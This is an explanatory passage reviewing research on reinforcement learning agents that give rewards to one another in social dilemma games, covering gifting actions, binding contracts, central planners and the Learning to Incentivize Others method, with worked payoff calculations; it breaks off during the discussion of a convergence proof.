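# Agents that reward one another in mixed-motive games: the methods, and what they assume about who is playing

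## What does it mean for one learning agent to reward another?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. At each step the agent observes its environment, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Training adjusts its policy, the rule (usually a neural network) that turns observations into actions, to increase the agent's total future reward. When several agents learn in the same environment, one agent's reward may depend on what the others do. In most of this research, all reward comes from the environment. In a smaller body of work, much of it since 2020, one agent can also give reward to another. The recipient learns from this reward too, so the giver can change how the recipient behaves.

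### Several learners in one environment

The standard model is the Markov game, described in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023). It has a set of environment states, a set of actions for each agent, and a transition function that gives the probability of the next state, given the current state and every agent's action. Each agent also has its own reward function and looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted sum of rewards. Discounting multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is between 0 and 1. Each agent usually sees only part of the state, such as the squares around it on a map.

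A game is cooperative if all agents have the same reward function and competitive if their rewards always sum to zero. In a mixed-motive game, the agents' interests partly coincide and partly conflict.

The simplest way to train agents in such a game is to give each an ordinary single-agent algorithm and let it treat the others as part of the environment. Such an agent is called a naive learner. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, deliberately made this assumption and described it as a kind of bounded rationality, because the agents don't reason about one another's learning. One problem is that each agent's environment keeps changing as the others learn. Mixed-motive games have a worse problem, which can be shown with a single-move game.

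### Why independent learners defect

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each player gets -1 if both cooperate and -2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets -3. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) and *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) both use these payoffs.

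If the other player cooperates, a player gets -1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. If the other defects, it gets -3 for cooperating and -2 for defecting. Cooperating raises the other player's payoff by 2, from -3 to -1 or from -2 to 0, but a player's own payoff gives it no reason to cooperate, because cooperating lowers that payoff by 1 whatever the other does.

A naive learner ends up defecting without working any of this out. Suppose the other player cooperates with probability q. Cooperating then earns 2q - 3 on average, and defecting earns 2q - 2. Defecting earns 1 more whatever q is, so each update that follows the learner's own reward lowers its probability of cooperating, and two such learners approach mutual defection, where each gets -2. Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, ran a close variant of this game, with payoffs of 3, 1, 4 and 0 in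 place of -1, -2, 0 and -3. Both learners started out cooperating a quarter of the time. After 4,000 episodes, the probability of mutual cooperation was 0.004%.

Leibo and colleagues test whether a game is a social dilemma using four payoffs: R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting against a cooperator and S for cooperating with a defector. The game is a dilemma if R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and if players have a reason to defect, which can be greed (T > R), fear (P > S) or both. The Prisoner's Dilemma above has both, with T − R and P − S each equal to 1.

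(Repeated play opens another way out, because an agent that remembers the last round can answer defection with defection. Work on that kind of reciprocity is much older. Incentives act on the payoffs instead.)

### The games that researchers use

Leibo and colleagues objected that cooperation in real dilemmas extends over time, comes in degrees and is a property of whole policies rather than single actions. Their sequential social dilemma is therefore a Markov game with a set of cooperative policies and a set of defecting policies, whose long-run payoffs satisfy the conditions above. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) extended the definition to any number of players. Everyone must do better if all cooperate than if all defect, and a cooperator must do better among cooperators than among defectors. A player must also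 do better by defecting than by cooperating, either when few others cooperate (fear) or when many do (greed).

Four games besides the Prisoner's Dilemma come up again and again.

Stag Hunt is another one-move game, with fear but no greed. Two players either hunt a stag or forage for mushrooms. *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (Wang, Beliaev and colleagues, 2021) studies a version in which hunting together gives each player 2, foraging gives 1 whatever the other player does, and hunting alone gives -2, -6 or -10, depending on how risky the experimenters make the game. Joint hunting is stable, since a player who leaves drops from 2 to 1, but it is hard to reach. When hunting alone gives -6, hunting has the higher expected payoff only if the partner hunts with probability above 7/8.

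Harvest is a grid game in which agents eat apples worth 1 each. Apples grow back faster where more apples remain nearby, and a patch picked bare stays bare until the episode ends. An agent that holds back keeps the patch alive for everybody but loses apples to its neighbours in the meantime. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) rebuilt several of these games in *SocialJax* to run quickly on modern hardware. In their open-field Harvest, selfish learners reached a mean return of 67, while learners that all received one common reward reached 420.

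In Cleanup, apples grow in a field only while a separate body of water stays clean enough, and each episode starts with too much waste for any apples to grow. An agent earns nothing for cleaning and is away from the apples while it cleans. This is a public goods dilemma, where an individual gives something up to provide a benefit for all, unlike Harvest, which is a commons dilemma because an individual gains by depleting a shared resource. In the 2025 version of Cleanup, selfish learners scored 0 and learners with a common reward scored 970.

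Yang and colleagues designed Escape Room, a game with N agents, a lever and a door. The door opens only when M agents pull the lever, and each of them loses 1 for doing so. Whoever then goes through the door gets 10 and ends the episode. With two agents and M = 1, the best joint result is 9, but the agent at the lever gets -1 and would have done better by not moving. If the winner gives that agent more than 1 but less than 10, both do better than if neither had moved.

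### A payment that changes the best choice

The same reasoning works in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose the first player promises the second a payment p for cooperating and nothing for defecting. Cooperating lowers the second player's payoff by 1 before the payment, so if p is above 1, that player does better by cooperating whatever the first player does. The second player's cooperation adds 2 to the first player's payoff, so the first player gains if p is below 2. Any payment between 1 and 2 therefore leaves both better off. The table shows the payoffs for p = 1.5, with the first player's payoff first.

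| First player, second player | No payments | Only the first promises 1.5 | Both promise 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | -1, -1 | -2.5, 0.5 | -1, -1 |
| Cooperate, defect | -3, 0 | -3, 0 | -1.5, -1.5 |
| Defect, cooperate | 0, -3 | -1.5, -1.5 | -1.5, -1.5 |
| Defect, defect | -2, -2 | -2, -2 | -2, -2 |

If only the first player promises a payment, the second cooperates, but the first still defects because nobody is paying it to cooperate. Each gets -1.5 instead of -2, so social welfare (the sum of the environment rewards) is -3, still below the -2 that mutual cooperation brings. If both promise payments, both cooperate, the payments cancel and each gets -1. Christoffersen and colleagues get the payoffs in the last column by penalizing defection instead, with a contract under which any defector pays the other player 1.5.

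Yang and colleagues derive a more general condition. Let η_C and η_D be the incentives a player receives for cooperating and for defecting. If the player learns by small steps in the direction of higher reward, its probability of cooperating changes in proportion to η_C - η_D - 1, so it learns to cooperate only when η_C exceeds η_D by more than 1. A gift of 1.5 given regardless of what the recipient does adds the same amount to both incentives, and the recipient keeps learning to defect.

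The calculation assumes that the recipient learns from the payment exactly as it learns from environment reward, which depends on how its designers built it. It also assumes that the first player pays as promised, although it would do better to keep the 1.5 once the second player has cooperated.

### Where the methods differ

How a method deals with broken promises depends on whether payment is an action or a commitment. Lupu and Precup (2020), in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, added a "give" action to each agent's repertoire and let the agents learn how to use it. Nothing binds such an agent to give, and Wang and colleagues prove that in a one-move game with zero-sum gifts it always earns more by giving nothing. Yang and colleagues instead gave each agent an incentive function, separate from its policy, and trained that function for its effect on what recipients later learn.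 Christoffersen and colleagues went furthest towards commitment. In their set-up, an agent proposes a contract before play, and if everyone accepts, the environment moves reward between the agents as the contract prescribes, so no agent can break it. The agents can still take any action, but the contract changes their payoffs. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) defends this kind of agreement over contracts that dictate actions, because specifying an action for every possible situation is a heavy burden.

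Methods also differ in whether the giver loses what it gives. Under Lupu and Precup's zero-sum rule, a gift of 1 lowers the giver's own reward by 1. Their two other rules let agents give from a budget that they cannot spend on themselves. The budget is 40 units per episode under one rule and one unit for every two apples collected under the other. Budgeted gifts add reward to the system, and Lupu and Precup warn that enough of it could draw agents away from the task and towards the gifts. Yang and colleagues penalize the incentive function for the reward it gives, multiplied by a weight that the designer picks. They set that weight to 1 in Escape Room, 0.0001 in Cleanup and 0 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. With a weight of 0, there is no penalty for giving, so the upper limit of 2 on a worthwhile incentive disappears.

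In Yang and colleagues' method, the recipient cannot refuse a reward, and they list selective acceptance as an open problem. Under formal contracts, any single agent can veto a contract, and it needs that power because a contract can take reward from it as well as give it. For example, a contract might require only the second player to give up 1.5 in reward if it defects. The first player still defects, so the second gets -3 by cooperating and -3.5 by defecting. It therefore cooperates, but it would have got -2 without the contract, so it would use its veto.

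Finally, an agent that rewards cooperation must be able to detect it. The incentive function of Yang and colleagues takes as input the giver's own observation and all the other agents' actions. In its ideal form, training also uses the recipients' internal parameters, although a decentralised variant estimates these from behaviour. Lupu and Precup's agents have far less information. Actions are private, the agents look identical, and a gift is split equally among all agents within range, so an agent cannot single out the neighbour that left the last apple on the tree. Contracts generally need a record of states and actions, but Christoffersen and colleagues show that states alone are enough when the resulting state reveals who deviated.

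### Built-in preferences and outside planners

Incentives between agents are one of several ways to make selfish learners cooperate. Another is to write concern for others into the agent's own reward. Hughes and colleagues did this with inequity aversion, an idea from behavioural economics. For two players the utility is

U_i = r_i - α max(r_j - r_i, 0) - β max(r_i - r_j, 0)

where r_i is the player's own reward and r_j the other's, α measures how much it minds being behind, and β how much it minds being ahead. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a lone defector is 3 ahead and so gets -3β in place of 0. If β is greater than 1/3, that is worse than the -1 from mutual cooperation, and the greed is gone. The fear gets worse, since a lone cooperator is 3 behind and now has -3 - 3α. The result resembles Stag Hunt: mutual cooperation has become stable and mutual defection still is.

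Social value orientation, a similar method, penalises an agent for straying from a target balance between its own reward and the average reward of the others. When Guo and colleagues moved that target from fully selfish to fully altruistic, the return in Cleanup rose from 0.02 to about 1,411. Agents don't reward one another under either scheme. The designer decides how much weight each agent gives to the others' rewards, and Wang and colleagues object that this assumes someone has the power to make agents altruistic. The objection is strong when the agents belong to different owners. It also applies to incentives, though less strongly, because somebody still has to build the channel through which a reward from one agent enters another's learning.

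The third option is a central planner. Baumann and colleagues added an outside agent to their two-player games that watched the players' actions and gave each player rewards or punishments of up to 3 to maximize total welfare. Since these incentives affect welfare only through what the players learn, the planner looked one learning step ahead and chose incentives that would move the players' next updates toward higher welfare. This required access to the players' parameters, or at least a model of them. Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma rose from 0.004% to 98.7%.

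After another 4,000 episodes of training with the planner switched off, mutual cooperation fell to 0.48% in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Stag Hunt, where the planner had brought it to 99.1%, it was 99.6%. Players in a Stag Hunt need help to reach mutual cooperation but not to maintain it, whereas in a Prisoner's Dilemma the temptation to defect returns as soon as the planner stops changing the rewards. The planner could maintain cooperation with only small changes to the rewards, because it began by rewarding cooperation and later switched to punishing defection, which by then rarely occurred. When it could only move reward from one player to the other, mutual cooperation was lower, at 91.4% in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 69.2% in Stag Hunt, where results varied widely between runs.

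A planner like this has no stake in the game, but an agent that gives others part of its own reward does. Such an agent will reward cooperation that benefits the group only so far as it gets enough of the benefit itself.

### Four ways for agents to be alike

Most experiments in this field use a homogeneous population, but "homogeneous" can refer to several kinds of similarity, and a population can have one kind without the others.

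Agents can share one policy, which means they all run the same network with the same parameters. In Cleanup, for instance, if one agent cleans while another eats, it is only because they stand in different places and so observe different things. Guo and colleagues provide both a shared-network and a separate-network version of their basic learner. The shared version trains faster, while the separate one lets agents keep their own conventions.

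Sharing a learning rule is a weaker condition. Each agent has its own parameters, but the same algorithm updates them all. Yang and colleagues trained their agents this way. In Cleanup, two agents with the same algorithm learned different roles, where one cleaned the river and the other collected apples and rewarded the cleaner.

All agents in a population can also have the same exchange terms, as when Lupu and Precup fix one gift size for all ten of their agents. Whether agents cooperate can depend on their terms being the same, as it does in reward exchange, a scheme that Guo and colleagues test. Every agent keeps a share s of its reward and passes on the rest. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating lowers a player's own reward by 1 and raises the other's by 2. If both players keep the same share, cooperating changes a player's utility by -s + 2(1 - s), which is positive if s is below 2/3.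 Two players that both keep 60% will therefore cooperate. If one keeps everything while the other still keeps 60%, both defect, because the player that shares would lose 0.6 by cooperating and get nothing back, while the other would lose 1 and get back only 0.8.

Last, the game can be symmetric, with the same actions and rewards open to every player. The Prisoner's Dilemma is symmetric because swapping the players changes nothing. Yang and colleagues also built an asymmetric version of Escape Room, in which one agent can only go to the door and the other can only go to the lever. The lever agent can never earn a positive reward from the environment, so the rewards between agents that solve the game all go from the door agent to the lever agent.

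## What happens when giving a reward is just one more action?

When giving a reward is just another action, an agent learns whether and when to give through ordinary reinforcement learning. No agent has a built-in reason to give or a model of how the others learn. Lupu and Precup tested three gifting rules with ten agents in Harvest, and under one of them the agents avoided a long collapse of the apple supply. By the end of training, though, the agents had almost stopped giving. Wang and colleagues proved that giving never benefits the giver in a one-move game, but they found that gifts can still change what the players of such a game learn.

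### Ten agents with two beams

Lupu and Precup controlled each agent with a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the total future reward that would follow each available action. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate, except that with probability ε it acts at random. Training began with ε at 1, so every action was random at first, and ε then fell steadily.

Each agent had two beams of equal range. The tagging beam removed another agent from the map for 25 steps. This didn't directly change either agent's reward, but the removed agent couldn't eat apples while it was gone. The gifting beam delivered gifts of 1 under one of the three rules: zero-sum, a fixed budget, or a replenishable budget that grew as the agent ate apples. Under the zero-sum rule, an agent could give as often as it liked, and lost 1 only if another agent was there to receive the gift. Lupu and Precup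 didn't let gifts from others refill the replenishable budget because they wanted to avoid a feedback loop.

In earlier work on Harvest without gifts, agents learned to pick apples fast and stripped the patches bare, and their returns crashed. Returns recovered only when the agents learned to tag one another so often that few enough stayed active for the apples to keep growing back. Lupu and Precup reproduced this. For about 1,000 episodes, all four groups (three with gifting, one without) performed alike. Then the group without gifts and both budget groups crashed, and their returns stayed low from roughly episode 1,500 to 3,500. The zero-sum group dipped slightly, recovered almost at once and reached its best performance around episode 2,500, nearly 2,000 episodes before the others.

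The others did get there. All four groups ended with the same number of active agents and the same equality of returns, so zero-sum gifting changed the route and not the destination. The evidence is also fairly thin: one game, with curves averaged over four sets of training settings and ten test episodes for each. (The measure of return counted gifts as well as apples. That can only have flattered the budget groups, whose gifts were new reward, and they crashed anyway.)

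Early in training, the zero-sum agents gave away more than they gathered and spent part of each episode with a negative running total. They gave less as they became better pickers, and gifting fell towards zero under all three rules. The budget groups' rate stayed slightly above zero only because agents with an empty budget used the give action to stand still.

### Why only the costly gifts helped

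Lupu and Precup offer two explanations, the first of which is about avoiding accidental gifts. While ε is high, an agent often fires its gifting beam by accident, and under the zero-sum rule it loses 1 reward whenever another agent is in range. It can avoid the loss by tagging whoever stands in front of it, so it has a reason to master the tagging beam long before the apples run short and tagging is needed to end the crisis.

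The firing rates support this. The number of active agents fell much earlier in the zero-sum group than in the others. Yet for most of the crisis, zero-sum agents fired the tagging beam about a quarter as often as agents without gifts, so their shots must have hit more often. Agents with budgeted gifts got no such lesson, because giving brought them neither reward nor penalty, whether or not anyone received the gift.

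The second explanation is that agents learned restraint from gifts. Lupu and Precup tested this by taking networks saved at intervals during training and running them with both beams disabled. Every group ended up picking greedily, but between episodes 1,500 and 3,000 the zero-sum agents were slower to become greedy and sometimes left an isolated apple on its tree. Their gifting rate levelled off over the same period, and Lupu and Precup believe the agents were using gifts to encourage restraint in one another.

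That second inference is weaker. Zero-sum agents had trained where accurate tagging kept the number of rivals down, and agents with fewer rivals may learn to grab less even without gifts. One could separate the two explanations by testing an action that took 1 from the agent's own reward whenever another agent was in range, but gave nothing to anyone. Lupu and Precup report no such test. Their result is good evidence that an action that lowers the agent's own reward can speed up learning, but only suggestive evidence that the agents learned to reward good behaviour.

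### Why nobody gives in a one-move game

Wang and colleagues removed the map, the beams and the long episodes, and asked what zero-sum gifting does to a game in which everyone moves once, at the same time. Suppose there are N players. Besides its ordinary action, each player i chooses a gift g_i of zero or more, which the other players share equally. Its payoff is then

u_i(s) - g_i + (sum of the other players' gifts) / (N - 1)

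where s lists everyone's ordinary actions and u_i(s) is what the game itself pays player i.

If we hold fixed the other players' choices and player i's own ordinary action, the first term can't change, because it depends only on ordinary actions. The last term can't change either, because it contains only other players' gifts. Player i's gift therefore affects only the term -g_i, which is largest when the gift is zero. This holds for every combination of the others' choices, so giving nothing strictly dominates giving, meaning that it always gives player i a higher payoff.

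No pure Nash equilibrium includes a gift. In such an equilibrium, each player takes one action with certainty and no player can gain by changing only its own action, but a player that gives can always gain by stopping. When nobody gives, the payoffs are those of the original game, so the extended game has the same pure equilibria as the original, with every player also giving nothing.

Suppose each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma can also give the other 1.5 of its own reward. Against a partner that cooperates and gives nothing, a player gets -1 for cooperating, -2.5 for cooperating and giving, 0 for defecting, and -1.5 for defecting and giving. If the partner gives 1.5 too, all four numbers rise by 1.5 and their order stays the same. The only pure equilibrium is still for both players to defect and give nothing, which leaves each with -2.

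A promise of 1.5 for cooperating did change the best choice in this game, because the payment depended on what the recipient did. Players who move simultaneously can't make their gifts depend on each other's actions unless something such as a contract ties payment to action in advance. Gifts could also affect choices in repeated play, which the proof doesn't cover. There, a player can base its next move on whether it has just received a gift, and Wang and colleagues note that this may create new equilibria.

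The proof holds even if the players differ in their payoffs, their actions and the gift sizes available to them. Each player still does best by keeping its reward.

### How learners can end up somewhere better

A game can have more than one equilibrium, and the proof doesn't establish which one learners will reach. Stag Hunt has two pure equilibria, joint hunting and joint foraging. Hunting is worthwhile only if the partner hunts with probability above 3/4 when the payoff for hunting alone is -2, above 7/8 when it is -6, and above 11/12 when it is -10. Learners that start out unsure of each other therefore tend to move towards foraging.

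An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting policies from which learning leads to it. Wang and colleagues measured how gifting changes the basin of joint hunting. In their model, each player has four options: hunt, forage, hunt and give, or forage and give. Each player holds a number for each option and picks an option with probability proportional to the exponential of that option's number, so the two-player system has eight dimensions. At every instant, each player's numbers move in the direction that most increases its own expected payoff, given its partner's current policy. The game is small enough to compute this direction exactly, so only the starting point varies.

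The experiments started the number for each of the two giving options between 3 below and 3 above the number for plain foraging, so the initial odds of choosing that option over plain foraging ranged from about 1 to 20 up to 20 to 1. They also tested every whole-number gift size from 1 to 20 at each of the three risk levels. The basin of joint hunting was always larger with gifting than without, and larger gifts helped more.

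The equations don't support their explanation, which is that gifts reduce the partner's risk and so make it more willing to hunt, because it loses less if it ends up hunting alone. A lone hunter that receives a gift of 10 ends up with 4 instead of -6, but if it had foraged, it would have received the same gift and ended up with 11. The gift raises the payoff of both actions equally, so the gap between them is still 7 and the gift drops out of the recipient's gradient.

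What does enter the gradient is the giver's own cost. Let a be a player's probability of hunting without a gift and b its probability of foraging without one. Let h be its total probability of hunting, G its total probability of giving, and H the partner's total probability of hunting. With a payoff of -6 for hunting alone and a gift of size γ, the logarithm of a/b changes at the rate

[a(1 - h) + bh] × (8H - 7) + γG(a - b)

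The first term comes from the payoffs of the original game, and it favours hunting only if the partner hunts more than 7/8 of the time. The second comes entirely from what the player loses by giving gifts. As the player learns to stop giving, the probability of giving shifts to the two plain actions, and this term favours whichever of them is already more likely.

For example, suppose both players hunt without a gift 40% of the time, forage without one 10% of the time, and split the remaining half equally between the two giving options. Each hunts 65% of the time, well below 7/8, and the first term is -0.37. With a gift of 10, the second term is +1.5, so hunting without a gift becomes more common relative to foraging without one. By the time gifts become rare, both players hunt often enough for joint hunting to sustain itself. Without the giving options, the same 4-to-1 odds of hunting would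 have each player hunting 80% of the time. That is still below 7/8, and with no second term to offset the first, both players would end up foraging.

A player that leans towards foraging gets the same push towards foraging. Most such players would have ended up foraging anyway, so on balance the push favours hunting. In this model, gifting works because giving lowers the giver's reward and learners stop doing it. This is close to Lupu and Precup's first explanation for Harvest.

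### What happened with deep Q-learners

Wang and colleagues then trained deep Q-networks, which have to estimate the payoffs from play. They ran each game 1,024 times from random starting networks, with a gift size of 10. The table shows the share of runs that reached the best equilibrium. Assurance is a milder version of Stag Hunt in which both players get 0 if they choose different actions. In the games with three and four players, every pair plays a Stag Hunt, and each player uses the same action against all its partners.

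| Game | Without gifting | With gifting |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance | 56.8% | 63.3% |
| Stag Hunt, hunting alone pays -2 | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| Stag Hunt, hunting alone pays -6 | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| Stag Hunt, hunting alone pays -10 | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Three players, -6 | 7.8% | 12.1% |
| Four players, -6 | 5.1% | 7.4% |
| Ten rounds in a row, -6 | 0.0% | 19.7% |

Gifting helped most where hunting was riskiest. In the safest Stag Hunt it seemed to hurt slightly, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the extra actions make exploration harder. The gap was only 3.4 points, less than two standard errors with this many runs, so I wouldn't rely on that explanation. A separate sweep over gift sizes showed that riskier games require larger gifts for gifting to help.

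Even with gifting, nearly four in five runs of the standard Stag Hunt ended in foraging. Gifting also helped less as players were added. In every run, the players had the same learning rule and gift size, so the percentages, unlike the proof, apply only to players that share both.

The exact model may not explain these results. A deep Q-learner estimates the value of hunting from a limited number of past rounds. If its partner happened to be generous while the learner was hunting often, that estimate could rise, and gifts might affect the recipient's choices after all.

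### What remains when the gifts stop

Wang and colleagues also followed one run in which both players started out giving often. The gifts tailed off, as the proof implies they should, and the players ended up hunting together. The two papers therefore don't conflict on this point, since gifts can matter during learning even if they are gone by the end. Whether any benefit lasts after the giving stops depends on the game.

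Baumann and colleagues found, by switching off their planner, that joint hunting can outlast the incentives that produced it but cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma can't. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, the 8H - 7 in the equation above becomes -1, since cooperating always earns 1 less than defecting. The second term shrinks as the gifts do, while the first keeps favouring defection, so gifting can delay defection but not prevent it. Harvest is like the Prisoner's Dilemma in this respect, at least for picking apples. With the beams disabled, an agent that holds back only leaves more apples for its neighbours, and every group in Lupu and Precup's experiment finished greedy. Only the skill of tagging lasted.

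*Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (Kölle, Hager and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for repeated games. The agents were Q-learners that used simulated quantum circuits in place of neural networks. Each pair played 2,000 episodes of 50 rounds, with a gift size of 1 and 15 runs per setting. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents with zero-sum gifts soon stopped giving and settled on mutual defection, like agents that couldn't give. A budget of 10 gifts per episode produced brief spells of cooperation and some one-sided exploitation. In a low-risk Stag Hunt, agents with zero-sum gifts did not learn to hunt after seeing their partner cooperate.

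This looks worse for gifting than the 19.7% that Wang and colleagues found over ten rounds, but the set-ups differ in important ways. Wang and colleagues used gifts ten times as large in a riskier game, conditions in which their own results suggest gifting should help most. In Kölle and colleagues' set-up, each agent saw what both players had done in the previous round but not whether either had given a gift, so it could not directly return a favour for one.

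Lupu and Precup had already pointed to this kind of obstacle. They borrow from evolutionary biology the idea that reciprocal altruism lasts only if individuals have many chances to help and can tell who takes without giving back. Harvest easily meets the first condition but fails the second, because the agents look identical and cannot remember which of them was generous. Giving every agent a visible identity would fix that, but each agent would then have to learn a separate gifting policy for every neighbour, which Lupu and Precup thought would not scale.

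*Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2020) describes a similar failure with chips instead of rewards. Each of three players starts with five chips of its own colour and on every turn must either give one to another player or discard it. Two players that swapped chips would tie and finish ahead of the third. Independent learners stop giving, and the game ends in a three-way draw. To show that swapping is beneficial, the experimenters replaced one player with a program that returned the first player's gifts.

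### A benefit that arrives too late

An agent has trouble learning to reward others even when it can see the action it is rewarding. Yang and colleagues explain why using the two-player Escape Room. Suppose the agent at the door sees its partner's action first and can then give the partner a reward of 2. The reward can depend on what the partner did, so the proof for simultaneous moves no longer applies.

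Suppose that in one episode the partner pulls the lever by chance. The first agent gets 10 if it leaves and gives nothing, or 8 if it leaves and gives 2. The partner has already pulled the lever, so the first agent gains nothing from the gift within this episode. The gift has its effect later, when the partner updates its policy and becomes a little more likely to pull the lever next time. It may take many such updates, over many episodes, before the door opens reliably.

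Ordinary reinforcement learning cannot connect the two because it credits an action only with the rewards that follow in the same episode. It counts the 2 against giving immediately, but credits each later 10 to whatever the agent did in the episode where it arrived. So the agent learns that giving loses reward, which is true within each episode but false over training as a whole. Lupu and Precup's budgets remove this penalty by letting agents give without losing reward, but the giver still gets no sign within the episode that its gift did any good.

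When Yang and colleagues added a give action to standard learners, the learners solved the symmetric Escape Room in only some runs and failed in the asymmetric version. Yang and colleagues then tried a giver with the same kind of action that kept its policy fixed while the recipient learned over many episodes. The giver updated its policy only afterwards, using its average environment reward in a set of test episodes. It learned to reward the recipient, but slowly.

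That is what one would expect if delay is the problem. But the slow giver also had a different partner, a simple Q-learner that stores its estimates in a table and adapts quickly, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of delay. Yang and colleagues needed a fast learner to keep the waiting periods manageable. They also limit the method to games with one giver and one recipient, since one agent has to stay unchanged while the other learns.

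Another response is to build in a rule for when to give, so that the policy doesn't have to learn one. In *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024), agents still give out of their own reward, but the share they give depends on an estimate of their relationship with the recipient. To estimate that relationship, an agent infers what the recipient observes and predicts how it will act. The delay no longer matters, because the agent doesn't have to learn from experience that giving benefits it. The drawback is that the designer again decides when an agent should be generous, which gifting as an ordinary action was meant to leave to the agents.

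## How can an agent learn which rewards will change another's behaviour?

Yang and colleagues dealt with the delay between a gift and its benefit by calculating the benefit instead of waiting for it. In their method, Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), the giver has a formula for how the recipient learns. The reward appears in that formula, so the giver can calculate how a slightly larger reward would have changed the recipient's next policy, and how that change would have affected the giver's own return. The central planner of Baumann and colleagues made a similar calculation from outside the game to raise the players' total reward, whereas each player in LIO makes it to increase its own environment reward.

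### One round of learning

A LIO agent's incentive function takes the agent's observation and the other agents' latest actions, and computes a reward for each of them. Every reward lies between zero and a ceiling, so a LIO agent can't punish the others.

Yang and colleagues set the ceiling at 3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and at 2 in Escape Room and Cleanup, high enough to outweigh what an agent loses by cooperating in each game. Choosing the ceiling therefore requires a rough estimate of that loss before training starts. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* describes this hand-set scale as an obstacle to using LIO in new games. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, report that agents trained with LIO cooperate less when the payoffs are rescaled.

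Each round of training has four steps. First, all agents play an episode. At step t, agent j receives

R_j,t = r_j,t + Σ_i g_ij,t

where r_j,t is its environment reward, g_ij,t is the reward that agent i's incentive function gives it, and the sum runs over all agents except j.

Second, each recipient updates its policy. The update is an ordinary policy gradient, which makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it:

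θ̂_j = θ_j + δ Σ_t G_j,t ∇_θ log π_j(a_j,t | o_j,t)

Here θ_j are the parameters of the recipient's policy π_j before the update, and θ̂_j are the parameters after it. The step size is δ, the recipient's action and observation at step t are a_j,t and o_j,t, and G_j,t is the discounted sum of R_j from step t to the end of the episode. Moving the parameters in the direction of the last factor, ∇_θ log π_j, makes a_j,t more likely.

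Third, all agents play a new episode with their updated policies.

Fourth, each giver i adjusts η_i, the parameters of its incentive function, to increase

E_i - w Σ_t γ^t Σ_j g_ij,t

where E_i is the giver's expected discounted environment reward in the new episode. The rest is a charge for the gifts it made in the first episode, with γ as the discount factor and w as a weight that the designer picks. Rewards that the giver received from others don't count towards E_i, because its policy has already learned from them.

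The gifts from the first episode can affect the new one only through the recipients' updated policies. The chain rule therefore splits the gradient of E_i into two factors for each recipient:

∇_η E_i = Σ_j (∇_η θ̂_j)ᵀ ∇_θ̂ E_i

The first factor measures how the recipient's new parameters depend on the giver's incentive parameters. It comes straight from the update formula, in which only G_j,t depends on η_i:

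∇_η θ̂_j = δ Σ_t ∇_θ log π_j(a_j,t | o_j,t) (∇_η G_j,t)ᵀ

The second factor measures how the giver's return depends on the recipient's new parameters:

∇_θ̂ E_i = E[∇_θ̂ log π̂_j(â_j | ô_j) Q_i(ŝ, â)]

Hats mark quantities from the new episode, E[...] is an average over play, and Q_i is the giver's expected return after the agents take joint action â in state ŝ. This is also a policy gradient, but it combines the recipient's policy with the giver's reward. The product of these two factors raises the reward for an action if the giver does better when the recipient takes that action more often.

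The new episode matters because it shows what the recipients do after they have learned. Yang and colleagues also tried a version that reused the first episode, reweighting it to approximate one played with the updated policies. In the asymmetric Escape Room, that version's results varied more from run to run, and the giver earned less and gave away more than it needed to.

### The same round in the Prisoner's Dilemma

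Suppose the first player rewards the second, which cooperates with probability q. The incentive function has just two parameters, η_C for cooperating and η_D for defecting. If we leave out discounting, the second player's update is

q̂ = q + δ(η_C - η_D - 1)

As before, q rises only if η_C exceeds η_D by more than 1.

If the first player cooperates with probability c, its expected environment reward in the next episode is -2 + 2q̂ - c. One more unit of η_C would have raised q̂ by δ and this reward by 2δ. One more unit of η_D would have lowered the reward by 2δ. With a step size of β for the incentives and no penalty for giving them, the first player adds 2βδ to η_C and subtracts 2βδ from η_D.

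In this example, δ is 0.1 and β is 1, and q starts at 0.5, η_C at 1 and η_D at 0.6. The incentives differ by only 0.4, so the second player's update is 0.1 × (0.4 - 1) = -0.06, and its probability of cooperating falls to 0.44. The first player then raises η_C to 1.2 and lowers η_D to 0.4, and the table continues from there.

| Round | η_C | η_D | η_C - η_D - 1 | q after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
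| 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | -0.6 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.4 | -0.2 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0.2 | +0.2 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 0.0 | +0.6 | 0.50 |

In the first two rounds, the second player cooperates less and less while the first keeps raising the reward for cooperating. An agent that judged its gifts by what happened next might well conclude that they didn't work. The LIO gradient points the right way from the start, because it measures how a slightly larger reward would have changed the update.

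### What the convergence proof needs

Yang and colleagues prove that two LIO agents converge to mutual cooperation in this game. The proof applies the calculation above to each player. Each gains 2 when the other cooperates, regardless of its own action and the incentives it receives, so η_C rises and η_D falls by the same amount in every round. Eventually the gap between η_C and η_D exceeds 1 for both players, and from then on both become steadily more likely to cooperate.

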